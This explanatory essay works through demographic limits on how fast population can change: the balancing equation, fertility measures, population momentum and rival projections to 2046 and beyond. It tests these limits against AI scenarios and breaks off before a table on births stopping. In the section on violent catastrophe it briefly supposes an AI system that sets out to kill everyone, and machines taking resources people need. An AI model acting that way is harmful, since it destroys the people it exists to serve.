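# How fast human populations can change: demographic limits on AI scenarios

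## What limits the speed of population change

Demography is the statistical study of the size and age structure of human populations, and of how births, deaths and migration change them. Population totals usually change slowly. In some forecasts and stories about artificial intelligence (AI), however, a couple of decades are enough for the world to empty because people lose interest in having children, for lifespans to reach centuries, for engineers to rewrite the human genome, or for machines to replace people. How far any of these changes could go in that time depends on demographic speed limits, meaning the most that a population's size, make-up or birth rate can change in a given period without mass killing. Some of these limits follow from arithmetic, so no technology can remove them. Others are only the fastest changes observed so far and deserve less trust.

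### The balancing equation

People enter a population by birth or by moving in, and leave it by death or by moving out. The US Census Bureau's *The Components of Demographic Change* calls the resulting bookkeeping the demographic balancing equation:

population at the end = population at the start + births − deaths + net migration

Net migration is arrivals minus departures. For the world as a whole it is zero, as the demographers Swanson and Tayman (2025), in *Human Extinction*, point out, so only births and deaths count. Ritchie and Mathieu (2023), in *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, put these at 132 million births and 63 million deaths in 2025, using United Nations (UN) figures. On a population of about 8.2 billion, the sum for one year is:

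8,200 million + 132 million − 63 million = 8,269 million

That is growth of 69 million people, or 0.84%.

The UN figures come from the UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024). The UN normally revises the series every two years, but in October 2026 it still listed the 2024 edition as its flagship report, with no successor. The numbers for 2025 are therefore projections published in July 2024, and they may be somewhat high. Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* that a paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick found that 37 countries had recently recorded about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3%. Nobody has shown that the UN's projections are that far off worldwide. If they were, world births would be about 120 million a year, growth would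 be 57 million instead of 69 million, and the population at the end of the year would be 0.15% lower.

A large error in births has little effect on the total population because one year's births make up only 1.6% of it. *What is demography?*, an introduction from the International Union for the Scientific Study of Population (IUSSP), distinguishes the population "stock" from the "flows" in and out of it. The stock is everyone alive, and the flows are the births, deaths and moves that change it each year. Today's stock is what remains of about a century of births.

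So a flow can collapse while the stock barely moves. South Korea's fertility rate in 2015 was nearly double what it was in 2023, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Demographic Winter Is Coming*. Imagine the whole world doing something similar, with annual births falling in equal steps from 132 million to 66 million over eight years, and hold deaths at 63 million a year. The world would miss out on 297 million births. Its population would still grow, from 8.2 billion to about 8.46 billion, which is 3.4% less than if births had stayed where they were. Even in the eighth year births would exceed deaths by 3 million. (Deaths will in fact creep up as the world ages, so that last year might show a slight fall.)

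Singapore's fertility rate fell from 1.24 children per woman to 0.87 in a decade, Aris reports, but its citizen population still grew by 0.7% in 2025. Immigration contributed to that growth, so the example cannot be applied directly to the world. The Singaporean government expects the citizen population to start shrinking only in the early 2040s. Part of the delay, there and elsewhere, is due to population momentum, which is the growth or decline that the present age structure would still cause even if fertility moved to replacement level at once.

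### Measuring births

Headlines about falling births mostly use the total fertility rate (TFR), which is the number of children a woman would have on average if she lived through one calendar year's birth rates at every age. Statisticians calculate it by working out the number of births per woman at each age in that year, then adding up these rates. If one in ten women at each age from 20 to 39 gave birth that year, and nobody did at other ages, the TFR would be 20 × 0.1 = 2.0.

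The UN puts the world's total fertility rate at 2.3, down from 3.3 in 1990. The second digit is uncertain. Swanson and Tayman collect three current estimates, 2.2, 2.25 and 2.29, and note that many countries register births incompletely, so statisticians have to fill the gaps with surveys and models.

That uncertainty matters for one question in particular, whether the world is above or below replacement fertility, the level at which a generation just replaces itself. The usual figure is 2.1. It comes from the net reproduction rate (NRR), the average number of daughters a newborn girl will bear, given current birth and death rates. Gietel-Basten and Scherbov (2019), in *Is half the world's population really below 'replacement-rate'?*, set it out like this:

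NRR = s × Σ L(x) × F(x), summed over ages 15 to 50

Here s is the share of newborns who are girls, F(x) is the birth rate at age x, and L(x) is the time a newborn girl can expect to live at age x, which is roughly her chance of still being alive then. Replacement means an NRR of 1. When 105 boys are born for every 100 girls, s is 0.488, so a woman needs 2.05 children on average to have one daughter. Because a few daughters die before they can have children, the requirement rises to about 2.1.

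The replacement level of fertility is higher where more girls die young. Gietel-Basten and Scherbov calculated a world replacement level of 2.29 for 2010–2015, with national levels from 2.06 in Luxembourg to around 2.7 in Nigeria and Chad. The world figure was 2.96 in the early 1950s. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick put it nearer 2.20 now. They think the world's total fertility rate is about the same, and conclude in *Terra Incognita* (2026) that humanity "is likely below replacement fertility" for the first time. The UN's central projection puts this two decades away. The disagreement matters for the long run, but falling below replacement does not immediately change the size of the population.

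The TFR can also mislead because it measures period fertility, which describes a single calendar year and mixes women of all ages. Cohort fertility counts the children that women born in the same year or period end up having. The two measures can differ widely. Our World in Data's *Why the total fertility rate doesn't necessarily tell us the number of births...* (2025) gives the example of an invented population in which every woman has two children. One year, half of the women due to have a child, except those in their last fertile year, put it off until the next. The TFR falls from 2.0 to 1.1, jumps to 2.9 the year after, and then returns to 2.0, but every cohort still ends up with two children per woman.

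In Japan, 1966 was a "fire horse" year in the astrological calendar, and many parents had a child a year earlier or later to avoid the bad luck. Demographers call such shifts in timing tempo effects, and changes in the number of children quantum effects. In *Cohort Fertility Measures Derived from WPP 2024*, the UN demographers Gonnella, Kantorova and colleagues (2025) compared period and cohort fertility for every country and found that swings in period fertility often had little effect on cohort fertility and never changed it suddenly.

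This is a reason to distrust forecasts that extend one bad year, but not to dismiss today's low birth rates as mere delay. According to *Global age-sex-specific fertility, mortality, healthy life expectancy (HALE), and population estimates*, cohort fertility has also peaked and begun to fall in every country since the women born in 1940, and it rebounds much less often than the TFR does. However, cohort fertility can't be fully measured until women finish having children. On the widest definition of childbearing age, which runs to 55, the final figure for women born in 1990 won't be available until 2045.

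### Arithmetic, biology and records

Whatever people choose, the arithmetic of ages, births and deaths limits how fast a population can change. Births cannot go below zero, so if deaths continue as in 2025, the world can lose at most 63 million people in the next year, or just under 0.8%. If nobody died and births stayed the same, the population would grow by 132 million, or 1.6%. Age groups are limited too, because everyone who will be 30 in 2046 is about 10 now, and no policy or invention can add to their number.

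Human biology limits how fast a population can change, because pregnancy takes nine months and growing up takes about eighteen years. A child conceived in December 2026 will be born around September 2027 and turn 18 in September 2045, so a baby boom that began today would produce hardly any adults or parents before 2046. The UN counts women aged 15 to 49 as being of childbearing age, and every woman who will be 20 or older in 2046 is already alive. Younger mothers account for a small share of births, and girls under 18 had about 3.5% of the worldwide total in 2024.

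Record rates are the fastest changes ever observed. Singapore's TFR fell by a tenth in a single year, from 0.97 in 2024 to 0.87 in 2025, so a fall of that size is possible. A fall of a third in one year might also be possible, because a record is not an upper limit.

People set all these records without AI, so past rates of change might be a poor guide if AI companions, AI-run economies or something nobody has thought of changed how people live. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, who expect fertility to stay low, allow that "all of this could change with AI". Records have also been a poor guide without AI. *Demographic Transitions Past and Present* (2026), a study of the shift from high to low birth and death rates, finds that countries which made the shift later made it substantially faster, so treating the early countries' pace as the maximum would have been wrong repeatedly.

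But the objection applies only to the record rates. A new era cannot overturn the rule that births cannot go below zero, because that rule does not rest on history. The length of a pregnancy was not inferred from how quickly societies change either. Biology is less rigid than arithmetic, and a technology that brought children to adulthood in five years would break the biological limit. But the newness of AI does not show that this could happen, which would take a separate argument about what technology can do to a growing body.

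A scenario in which births fall faster than they ever have may still come true, but one with more 30-year-olds in 2046 than there are 10-year-olds today is impossible.

### What "apart from violent catastrophe" leaves out

These limits apply only without war, plague or mass killing, whoever or whatever does the killing. Births cannot fall below zero, which limits how fast childlessness can shrink a population, but the deaths term in the balancing equation has no comparable limit, because in principle everyone alive could die in one year. Demography therefore provides no argument against a scenario in which an AI system sets out to kill everybody. Excluding such scenarios here is not a judgment about how likely they are.

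This analysis includes ordinary deaths from old age, illness and accidents, at roughly their present rates. The line between ordinary and exceptional deaths is somewhat unclear because death rates vary from year to year. In 2020, the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, about 5 million more people died than in 2019, according to Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024). Those additional deaths equalled about 0.06% of the world's population, so a plague would have to be far deadlier to empty the world quickly. Slow neglect is harder to classify, for instance if food or medical care ran short because machines had taken the resources. It would not require violence, but it would still reduce the population by increasing deaths, so the limit on how far births can fall would not prevent a rapid decline.

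The limit on how fast falling births can shrink a population is the same whatever causes the fall. People might stop having children because they prefer the company of machines or cannot afford a family, a government might forbid births, or someone might release a virus that sterilises without killing. These events differ morally, and some are violent, but births enter the equation only as a number, which cannot fall below zero. The maximum rate of decline calculated for zero births therefore applies to all of them, as long as death rates do not also rise.

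### The stories and the twenty-year horizon

Four groups of stories are worth testing against these limits:

- People stop having children, or nearly stop, and the population shrinks. This works through births alone.
- The population swells, because lives become very long or because births boom. Deaths fall, or births rise, or both.
- Genetic engineering remakes humanity. The total may not change at all. What changes is the make-up of the population, and if the engineering works only on embryos, that depends on how quickly new cohorts replace old ones.
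- Machines take over. A digital mind, meaning a mind that runs on computers, whether an AI system or an emulated human brain, has no place in the balancing equation for humans. Copying one takes neither nine months nor eighteen years.

The test covers 2026 to 2046, starting in 2026 because some forecasters expect very capable AI soon. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, moved one forecaster's median date for AI that fully automates coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group shortened its timelines again slightly in its second-quarter update.

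Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company Google DeepMind, describes a series of AI milestones. "Minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, and full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that Legg sees even odds of minimal AGI by 2028 and expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

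These forecasts may well be too early, but rapid population change by 2046 is most plausible if they are right. If minimal AGI arrived around 2028, full AGI would follow between 2031 and 2034, leaving twelve to fifteen years before 2046. Birth rates could change a great deal in that time, but the first babies born after full AGI would still be children in 2046, aged fifteen at most.

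## Why populations keep growing or shrinking after birth rates change

In 2005, women in Indonesia were having slightly more daughters than needed to replace themselves, with a net reproduction rate of 1.09. If the rate had dropped to exactly 1 that year, the number of women and girls would still have grown from 113 million to about 150 million. Japan's rate was 0.62, and if it had risen to 1, the number of women and girls there would still have fallen from 65 million to about 57.5 million. Espenshade, Olgiati and Levin (2011), in *On Nonstable and Stable Population Momentum*, made these projections with constant death rates and no migration, so the growth and decline come entirely from the ages of the people already alive.

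Demographers measure this effect, called population momentum, with a ratio, M, which is the size at which a population would eventually level off divided by its current size. The calculation assumes that fertility moves immediately to replacement level and stays there, death rates at each age never change, and nobody migrates. A population with an M of 1.4 would grow by 40%. One with an M of 0.9 would shrink by 10%, which demographers call negative momentum.

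The French demographer Paul Vincent worked out the idea in 1945 and called it a population's "potential increase". His figures for 1935 ranged from 1.08 in Austria, Belgium and France to 1.60 in Puerto Rico and Honduras. Nathan Keyfitz named it momentum and gave a simple formula for it in 1971, when poorer countries were growing at unprecedented rates. Feichtinger, Rau and Novák recount in *On the momentum of pseudostable populations* (2025) that some people at the 1974 World Population Conference in Bucharest refused to believe that Brazil would still grow by about two-thirds even if fertility fell immediately to replacement level.

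### Stable and stationary populations

Keyfitz began with a stable population, which forms when birth and death rates at every age stay the same for a long time. The share of people at each age is then constant, and the total grows or shrinks by the same percentage every year. A stationary population is a stable population with zero growth, so its births equal its deaths and the number of people at each age never changes. The university course notes *Stable population model* describe human populations as fairly stable over most of history. Few are stable now, because birth and death rates have changed so much within one lifetime.

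A growing stable population is younger than a stationary one with the same death rates, because each year's cohort is larger than the last. If fertility in the growing population drops to replacement, young women have fewer children than their mothers did, but they greatly outnumber the old, so births keep exceeding deaths until the large cohorts grow old.

### Keyfitz's formula

For a stable population, Keyfitz showed that:

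M = (e0/μ) × (b/r) × ((R0 − 1)/R0)

Here e0 is life expectancy at birth and μ is the mean age at which women have children in the eventual stationary population. The other symbols describe the population before the change, where b is the birth rate (births per person per year), r is the growth rate and R0 is the net reproduction rate. Demographers usually apply the formula only to women and girls.

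Take 1,000 women and girls in an invented population where everyone lives to exactly 70, every mother gives birth at 27, and the total grows by 2.5% a year. Births grow by 2.5% a year as well, and mothers are 27 years older than their daughters, so each generation is e^(27 × 0.025) = 1.96 times as large as the one before. That is R0. The birth rate follows from the requirement that the 70 cohorts alive add up to the whole population:

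b = r/(1 − e^(−70r)) = 0.025/0.826 = 0.030

Putting these into Keyfitz's formula gives:

M = (70/27) × (0.0303/0.025) × (0.964/1.964) = 1.54

So the population still grows by about 54% after fertility drops to replacement.

A head count gives the same answer and shows why the formula works. Of the 1,000 women and girls, 594 are under 27. Each of them will have exactly one daughter, and the women over 27 will have no more. Spread over the 27 years of a generation, those 594 daughters are born at a rate of 22 a year. Each lives for 70 years, so the population settles at 22 × 70 = 1,540. In a stationary population of 1,000, only 386 would be under 27, and one daughter each would keep the total at 1,000.

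The last two factors in the formula, b/r and (R0 − 1)/R0, multiply to 0.594, the share of the population under 27. The factor e0/μ converts that share into a final size. When some girls die young and women have children at various ages, the product of the two factors is no longer a simple share, but the formula still holds as long as fertility falls by the same proportion at every age.

Births do respond at once. They fall from 30 a year to 15 on the day of the change, but deaths are only 5 a year, because the people now dying belong to the small cohorts born 70 years ago. Births then climb back towards 30 as larger cohorts reach 27. (In this artificial population they go on rising and falling in 27-year waves, and the total swings between about 1,490 and 1,590. Real women have children at different ages, so the waves fade.)

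The course notes *Population Momentum* (2017) give James Frauenthal's approximation as M ≈ b × e0/√R0. If births stayed at 30 a year permanently, the population would grow to b × e0, or 2.12, times its present size. But births drop by a factor of R0 and then partly recover, and dividing by √R0 puts the final number of births between the original number and the reduced one. For the invented population the approximation gives 1.51, which is close enough for most purposes.

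### Populations that are not stable

Keyfitz's formula can be badly wrong for a country whose fertility has recently changed. Samuel Preston and Michel Guillot published a version in 1997 that works for any age structure:

M = Σ (c(a)/s(a)) × w(a), summed over ages up to the end of childbearing

In this formula, c(a) is the share of the population now aged a, and s(a) is the share who would be that age in the stationary population. The weight w(a) is the average number of daughters that a newborn girl will have after age a, at replacement fertility, divided by μ. The weights sum to 1. They are equal throughout childhood and fall to zero by the end of the childbearing years. A surplus of ten-year-olds therefore adds much more to momentum than a surplus of forty-year-olds. In a stable population, the ratio c(a)/s(a) becomes b × e0 × e^(−ra), and the sum reduces to Keyfitz's formula.

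The general formula for M uses the ages at which women have children, but not the current level of fertility. A collapse in births therefore does not change M immediately. M declines over the following decades as smaller cohorts fill the younger ages.

Espenshade and colleagues calculated how much this matters. Momentum was almost the same in Chad and Mongolia in 2005, at 1.46 and 1.45. Fertility in Chad was still high, and Keyfitz's formula gives 1.49, which is nearly right. Fertility in Mongolia had already fallen below replacement, so the same formula gives 0.96, a slight decline instead of 45% growth. The difference comes from the large cohorts born when Mongolian fertility was high. For the whole world in 2005, Keyfitz's formula gives 1.17 and the general formula gives 1.40.

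### How momentum rises and falls

Most countries have moved, or are moving, from high birth and death rates to low ones. *Population Momentum Across the Demographic Transition* (Blue and Espenshade, 2011) traces M through this change in 16 countries, using historical records and UN projections. Death rates usually fall before birth rates do, so more children survive, the population becomes younger than its stationary counterpart, and M rises. M then falls once fertility falls.

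In the 11 developing countries, M peaked at between 1.4 and 1.6, but in Europe it reached only about 1.2. European death rates fell slowly, over more than a century in Sweden, whereas developing countries could adopt existing medicine, so survival improved much faster. France had no such peak because its birth and death rates fell more or less together. Belgium, Finland and Sweden seemed to have finished the transition by the mid-twentieth century, but then the baby boom raised their momentum again.

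Blue and Espenshade also point out that almost every country that reached low fertility and low mortality later fell below replacement fertility. Feichtinger and colleagues modeled such a continuing fall mathematically using a "pseudostable" population, in which death rates stay fixed and fertility falls by the same percentage each year. Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico came close to this model between 1985 and 2020, with fertility falling by around 2% a year.

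In this model, M follows an S-shaped curve over time. It was close to e0/μ (life expectancy divided by mean age at childbearing) in the distant past, when fertility was extremely high, and it falls towards zero as fertility keeps declining. In Colombia in 1985, life expectancy was 71.12 years and the mean age at childbearing was 27.79, which gives an upper limit of 2.56. According to the 2023 working paper version, an immediate change to replacement fertility can multiply a population by at most two to three, while the greatest possible decrease is 100%.

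This is because, in the invented population above, M is 70/27 times the share of people under 27. That share cannot exceed 100%, so M cannot exceed 2.59, however high fertility used to be. But the share can fall to zero. If everyone were past childbearing age, a return to replacement fertility would produce no births, and the population would die out.

Real populations are far from both limits. Among the 176 countries that Espenshade and colleagues examined, M in 2005 ranged from 0.81 in Bulgaria to 1.76 in Oman. M would get close to zero only after a generation or more of hardly any births.

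In the model, the delay between fertility falling below replacement and M dropping below 1 is also unexpectedly regular. It is about 22 years when the mean age at childbearing is 30 and life expectancy is 79: 22.1 years if fertility falls by 2% a year and 21.2 years if it falls by 5%. Feichtinger and colleagues had to assume that all women give birth at the same age and that everyone dies at the same age to prove their main results, but simulations with realistic death rates showed the same pattern.

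### Negative momentum

Suppose the invented population had instead been shrinking by 1% a year, with a net reproduction rate of 0.76, or roughly 1.6 children per woman. Only 306 of every 1,000 women and girls would be under 27. If fertility immediately rose to replacement, those 306 would have 306 daughters over 27 years, or 11.3 a year, and the population would still shrink by about a fifth, settling at 793. Births would jump from 10 to 13 a year, but 20 women a year would be dying, because older women belong to larger cohorts than younger ones.

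Europe was the first large region where population momentum turned negative. In *Europe's Population at a Turning Point*, Lutz, O'Neill and Scherbov (2003) found that this happened around 2000 in the 15 countries then in the European Union, after three decades of low fertility. The effect was small at first. If fertility had risen to replacement at once, the population would still have grown for 15 years, because the baby-boom generation was so large, and then fallen to 15 million below its starting level by 2100.

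Each further decade of low fertility made the eventual loss larger. Lutz and colleagues calculated it for a total fertility rate of 1.5, roughly the actual level, and for 1.8, their estimate of what it would have been if women had stopped postponing births:

| Further years of low fertility before a return to replacement | Population loss by 2100 with a TFR of 1.5 | Population loss by 2100 with a TFR of 1.8 |
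|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 million | 15 million |
| 10 | 55 million | 34 million |
| 20 | 88 million | 49 million |
| 30 | 118 million | 63 million |
| 40 | 144 million | 77 million |

The gap between the last two columns is due to tempo effects. Even if women who postpone births eventually have just as many children, fewer children are born during the postponement, so there are fewer mothers later. A change in timing alone can therefore make a population permanently smaller. Lutz and colleagues left out migration and gains in life expectancy, both of which could offset some of the loss.

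By 2005 M for Europe as a whole was 0.93, according to Espenshade and colleagues. It was 0.84 in Germany and in Italy, and 0.82 in Ukraine.

### China and the world today

China's population kept growing for about three decades after its birth and death rates began to imply eventual decline. Wang, Guo and Mao (2008), in *21世纪中国人口负增长惯性初探* (a first look at China's negative growth momentum in the 21st century), calculated that China's intrinsic growth rate was already negative in 1990. This is the rate at which the population would eventually grow or shrink if current birth and death rates continued indefinitely. *Population Negative Momentum under Low Fertility in China* (2020), which uses the Preston–Guillot formula, dates the start of negative momentum to around 2020. The population began to shrink in 2022.

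Thirty years is longer than the 22 years we would expect from Feichtinger and colleagues' model. Falling death rates probably explain some of the difference, since the model holds death rates constant and their decline contributed heavily to China's momentum.

China's population decline will speed up even if births do not fall further. The research firm Rhodium Group applied 2024 death rates to the current population and found that annual deaths would reach around 15 million by 2035, as the large number of people born in the 1950s grow old. If births stayed at their 2025 level, deaths would come to exceed births by 7.6 million a year, or about half a percent of China's population.

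The world's population momentum is still positive. The United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) attribute 79% of projected population growth up to 2054 to today's youthful age structure, which adds about 1.4 billion people, or 17% of the 2024 population. The 17% isn't directly comparable with the 40% that Espenshade and colleagues found for 2005, because they measured growth to a stationary population and the UN figure stops after thirty years. Some of the growth still to come in 2005 has also happened since.

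Blue and Espenshade wrote in 2011 that world momentum would "soon" fall below 1 if low fertility spread as the UN then expected. It evidently hasn't yet, but the delay in the pseudostable model gives a rough idea of when it might. If Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick are right that world fertility is dropping below replacement about now, momentum would fall below 1 in the late 2040s, or in the 2050s if the world took as long as China. It would happen later still under the UN's central projection, in which fertility falls below replacement two decades from now.

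### What momentum can and cannot limit by 2046

Momentum measures how much a population would grow or shrink if fertility moved immediately to replacement and stayed there, but fertility has no particular reason to stop at that level. Feichtinger and colleagues call M a conservative estimate, meaning that a growing population will grow by at least that much. Nigeria is an example. The encyclopedia article *Momentum of Population Growth* reports a UN projection in which Nigerian fertility fell to replacement in 2000 and the population grew from 114 million to 183 million by 2050. Fertility actually stayed far above replacement, and Nigeria already has well over 200 million people.

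But M is a minimum only if fertility approaches replacement from above and stays there. In most countries that have reached replacement, fertility has kept falling, so the growth expected from momentum may not happen. The objection is therefore correct, and positive momentum is not a reason to dismiss a scenario in which AI leads people to have far fewer children.

The two invented populations give a sense of how much fertility can change the outcome within twenty years. Each starts with 1,000 women and girls, and all the mothers in those twenty years are already alive at the start:

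| Daughters per woman from now on | Growing population after 20 years | Shrinking population after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| No change (1.96 or 0.76) | 1,649 | 819 |
| 1 (replacement) | 1,263 | 874 |
| 0.5 | 1,063 | 757 |

At half a daughter per woman, which is about one child, the growing population still ends up slightly larger than it began. The shrinking population gets smaller even if fertility recovers fully on the first day. In all six cases, age structure determines whether the population grows or shrinks, although fertility strongly affects by how much. The world in 2026 is somewhere between these two populations. It is much older than the growing one, so fertility of half a daughter per woman might well cause it to start shrinking before 2046.

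Age structure does fix the number of potential mothers, apart from the effects of migration and unusual mortality. The United Nations put the number of women aged 15 to 49 at just under 2 billion in 2024 and expects it to keep rising until the late 2050s, when it would reach about 2.2 billion. Since nearly all the potential mothers of 2046 are already alive, a shortage of mothers cannot cause a worldwide collapse in births by then. A collapse would require women to have far fewer children each. With 10% more women, births per woman would need to fall by 9% just to keep the number of births from rising. A worldwide baby boom would likewise have to come mainly from more children per woman, since the number of potential mothers can grow by only about a tenth.

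Deaths from old age over the next two decades are largely predictable if death rates stay at current levels, because everyone who will be over 70 in 2046 is already over 50. They would be less predictable if people began living longer. Population momentum doesn't limit how far the number of children per woman can fall. Even in a young population, that number could in principle reach zero.

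## Projections for the next twenty years, and the case in which births stop

Demographers calculate how a population would change under any number of births, including zero, by moving each age group forward in time, subtracting deaths and adding births. The UN and most other population forecasters use this method, known as cohort-component projection.

### One five-year step

Swanson and Tayman print US Census Bureau estimates of the world's population by age, which are enough for an example. They add up to 8,056 million people in 2024, about 100 million fewer than the UN's estimate for the same year. A projection from 2024 to 2029 takes four steps:

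1. Make everyone five years older and remove the deaths. There were 600.2 million people aged 20 to 24 in 2024. At recent death rates 99.65% of them survive five years, so 598.1 million will be 25 to 29 in 2029. The same calculation for every age group leaves 7,728 million people, all aged five or over, after 328 million deaths.
2. Calculate the births. For each age group, multiply the average number of women by the yearly birth rate at that age, and then by five. If 297 million women aged 25 to 29 had 0.12 births each per year, they would have 178 million babies. All the age groups together would have about 660 million if births stayed near 132 million a year.
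3. Remove the babies who die before the five years are over. That leaves roughly 640 million children under five.
4. Add net migration, which is zero for the world.

The total for 2029 is 7,728 + 640 = 8,368 million. The next step starts from these new age groups.

The physicist Chong Qi gives the same procedure for single years of age. In slightly simplified notation, Qi (2026), in *Human population dynamics as a Bayesian inverse transport problem*, has:

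P(a + 1, t + 1) = s(a, t) × P(a, t)

P(0, t + 1) = Σ f(a, t) × P(a, t), summed over all ages

P(a, t) is the number of people aged a in year t, s is their chance of surviving the year, and f is the number of births per person at that age. Forecasters accept these equations but disagree about the future values of s and f, especially f.

### The Hamilton-Perry shortcut

The Hamilton-Perry method, which Swanson and Tayman use, needs no separate records of births and deaths, only two counts of the population by age, usually five or ten years apart. It compares the size of the same cohort in both:

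cohort change ratio = number aged x + 5 now ÷ number aged x five years ago

In 2019 there were 591.4 million people aged 20 to 24. Five years later there were 589.4 million aged 25 to 29, so the ratio is 0.9965, which is the 99.65% survival rate used in the example above. For a single country, the ratio would also include migration and could be greater than 1.

This doesn't work for the youngest children, who were not alive at the first count. For them, Swanson and Tayman use a child-adult ratio, the number of children under five divided by the number of people aged 15 to 44. In 2024 it was 646.2 million ÷ 3,537.7 million = 0.183. If the ratio stays the same, the 3,649 million people aged 15 to 44 in 2029 will have 667 million children under five, and the world population will be 8,394 million, which is within 0.3% of the longer calculation.

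The drawback of this shortcut is that whatever happened between the two counts becomes a permanent feature of the projection. Here the period is 2019 to 2024, which includes the COVID-19 pandemic.

Some forecasters ignore ages and fit a curve to past population totals. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) gets a world population peak in 2030 this way, though it allows that the peak could come a decade or two later. A 2030 peak would require births to halve, or deaths to double, within about four years, because there are now about twice as many births as deaths. *Peak Population Projections*, a post on Do the Math, a blog at the University of California, San Diego, describes two curve fits that gave peaks in 2042 and 2033. The blogger called them "embarrassingly crude" and built an age-based model of six world regions instead.

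### Rival projections

The UN Population Division expects the world's population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall slightly to 10.2 billion by 2100. It puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier.

The central scenario of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute in Austria, is similar. IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) projects that the world's population will peak around 2080 and then fall 2.4% by 2100, which implies about 10 billion people in that year.

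Other forecasters expect a much earlier peak. Aris reports that the figures in Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's *Terra Incognita* put the peak at about 9 billion around 2056. Earth4All's *Global population could peak below 9 billion in 2050s* projects a peak of just under 9 billion in about 2050, or 8.5 billion if the world invests heavily in education, health and economic development. Do the Math's *Population "What If" Games* gives one of the lowest projections, which assumes that fertility keeps falling and death rates slowly rise.

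| Projection | Peak | Mid-2040s | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Population Division | 10.3 billion, mid-2080s | 9.4 billion | 10.2 billion |
| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick | 9 billion, about 2056 | 8.8 to 9.0 billion | no figure reported |
| Swanson and Tayman, fertility falling indefinitely | 8.8 billion, mid-2040s | 8.8 billion | 5.2 billion |
| Do the Math, low fertility and worsening death rates | 8.7 billion, 2040 | 8.6 billion | 4.4 billion |

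Some of these entries are estimates. A population that peaks at 9 billion in 2056 has to be close to 9 billion ten years earlier, since growth slows before a peak. The Swanson and Tayman figures come from applying their ratios one step at a time.

The highest projection is only about 9% above the lowest in the mid-2040s, but more than twice as high in 2100. One reason is that most of the people who will be alive in the mid-2040s have already been born, so future fertility affects only the number of people under about 20. By 2100 nearly everyone alive will have been born after 2024, many to parents who were also born after 2024. If fewer girls are born in the first generation, there will be fewer women to have children in the next.

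Forecasters also disagree less about near-term fertility. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) compares UN projections for 130 countries and territories with those of a neural network. In the 43 where fertility was moderately low in 2023, the neural network projects an average fall of 0.15 children per woman by 2038, and the UN projects 0.05. Worldwide, a difference of 0.1 children per woman is about 4% of births, or 6 million a year. Over twenty years that is 120 million people, little more than 1% of the population.

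The larger disagreement is over whether very low fertility will recover. In countries whose populations have already peaked, the UN assumes that fertility will rise gradually to 1.4 children per woman by 2100 (range 1.2 to 1.8), according to *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Think*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect only a small rebound as women have the children they postponed. They guess that fertility will stay near 1 in East Asia, around 1.2 in Latin America and perhaps 1.5 in northern Europe. Fernández-Villaverde thinks world population is more likely to peak around 2055, as it does in the UN's low-fertility scenario.

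The evidence favours the view that fertility will not rebound. In *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears find that low cohort fertility has not rebounded, and they expect it to persist. The UN's 2024 projection for the population in 2100, reported in *UN projects world population to peak within this century*, is also 700 million lower than its projection a decade earlier. Projections have erred in both directions, however. IIASA raised its estimates for 2100 over roughly the same period, as the political scientist Roger Pielke points out in *Birth Dearth or Baby Boom*.

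Death rates matter almost as much as births in the long run. Do the Math set fertility to 2.1 everywhere at once and varied only survival. With the UN's steady improvements in survival, the population reached 10.35 billion in 2100 and was still growing. With death rates fixed at their 2023 level, it peaked at 9.29 billion in 2069. If survival got worse at the rate it had been improving, the population peaked at 8.83 billion in 2047 and fell to 6.7 billion by 2100.

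### Extrapolating to extinction

Swanson and Tayman's main projection assumes that fertility never stops falling. The child-adult ratio fell by 7.5% between 2019 and 2024, so they reduce it by another 7.5% every five years. In this projection, the population falls to 2.8 billion in 2124 and 273,000 in 2274, and the last people die in 2394. They think extinction could plausibly happen by 2359, when nobody under 65 would be left to look after older people. The same method applied to UN data puts extinction in 2430.

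This projection extrapolates a very long way from one five-year change, part of which occurred during a pandemic. By 2109 the projected child-adult ratio is below 0.05, which corresponds to about 0.6 children per woman worldwide. South Korea, which has had some of the lowest national fertility on record, fell to 0.72. Every country could conceivably go lower than that and keep falling, but five years of data aren't enough to establish that this will happen.

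Swanson and Tayman also treat the world as one population with one ratio. But groups that have more children become a larger share of the total, which pushes the average up. Do the Math shows how strong this effect can be. When its model held each region's fertility at its 2019 level and used the UN's survival rates, Africa's 4.4 children per woman took the world population to 18 billion by 2100, even though every other region was shrinking or growing slowly by then. A model with a single world average could not have produced this result, though the blog calls it unrealistic and African fertility is in fact falling.

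Swanson and Tayman consider a recovery to replacement fertility implausible. They also note that the UN's projection would end in extinction if extended far enough, because fertility in it is 1.84 by 2100. Any fertility rate that stays below replacement forever leads to extinction, but the timing varies widely. In IIASA's central scenario, where fertility settles at 1.75, there are still 4.2 billion people in 2300. Its four scenarios differ by a factor of 1.6 in 2100 and a factor of 16 in 2300, when they range from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion people. This spread is a good reason to distrust any single figure for 2300, including the computer scientist Subhash Kak's forecast of about 100 million.

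Spears and Vyas (2023), in *Long-term population projections*, found that the size at which the world's population stabilises, if it ever does, will depend on when fertility starts to rise towards replacement. They calculate that without such a rise, four-fifths of all the births that will ever occur have already happened. They treat this as one of several possible futures, whereas Swanson and Tayman "agree that extinction will happen".

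The dispute makes little difference to projections for the next two decades. Even on the path to extinction in 2394, the population in 2044 is about 8.8 billion, which is more than today.

### If births had stopped in 2024

Swanson and Tayman also calculated what would have happened if nobody had been born after 2024. They kept the cohort change ratios and set the number of new children to zero. They report the total every twenty years, and their ratios give the years in between:

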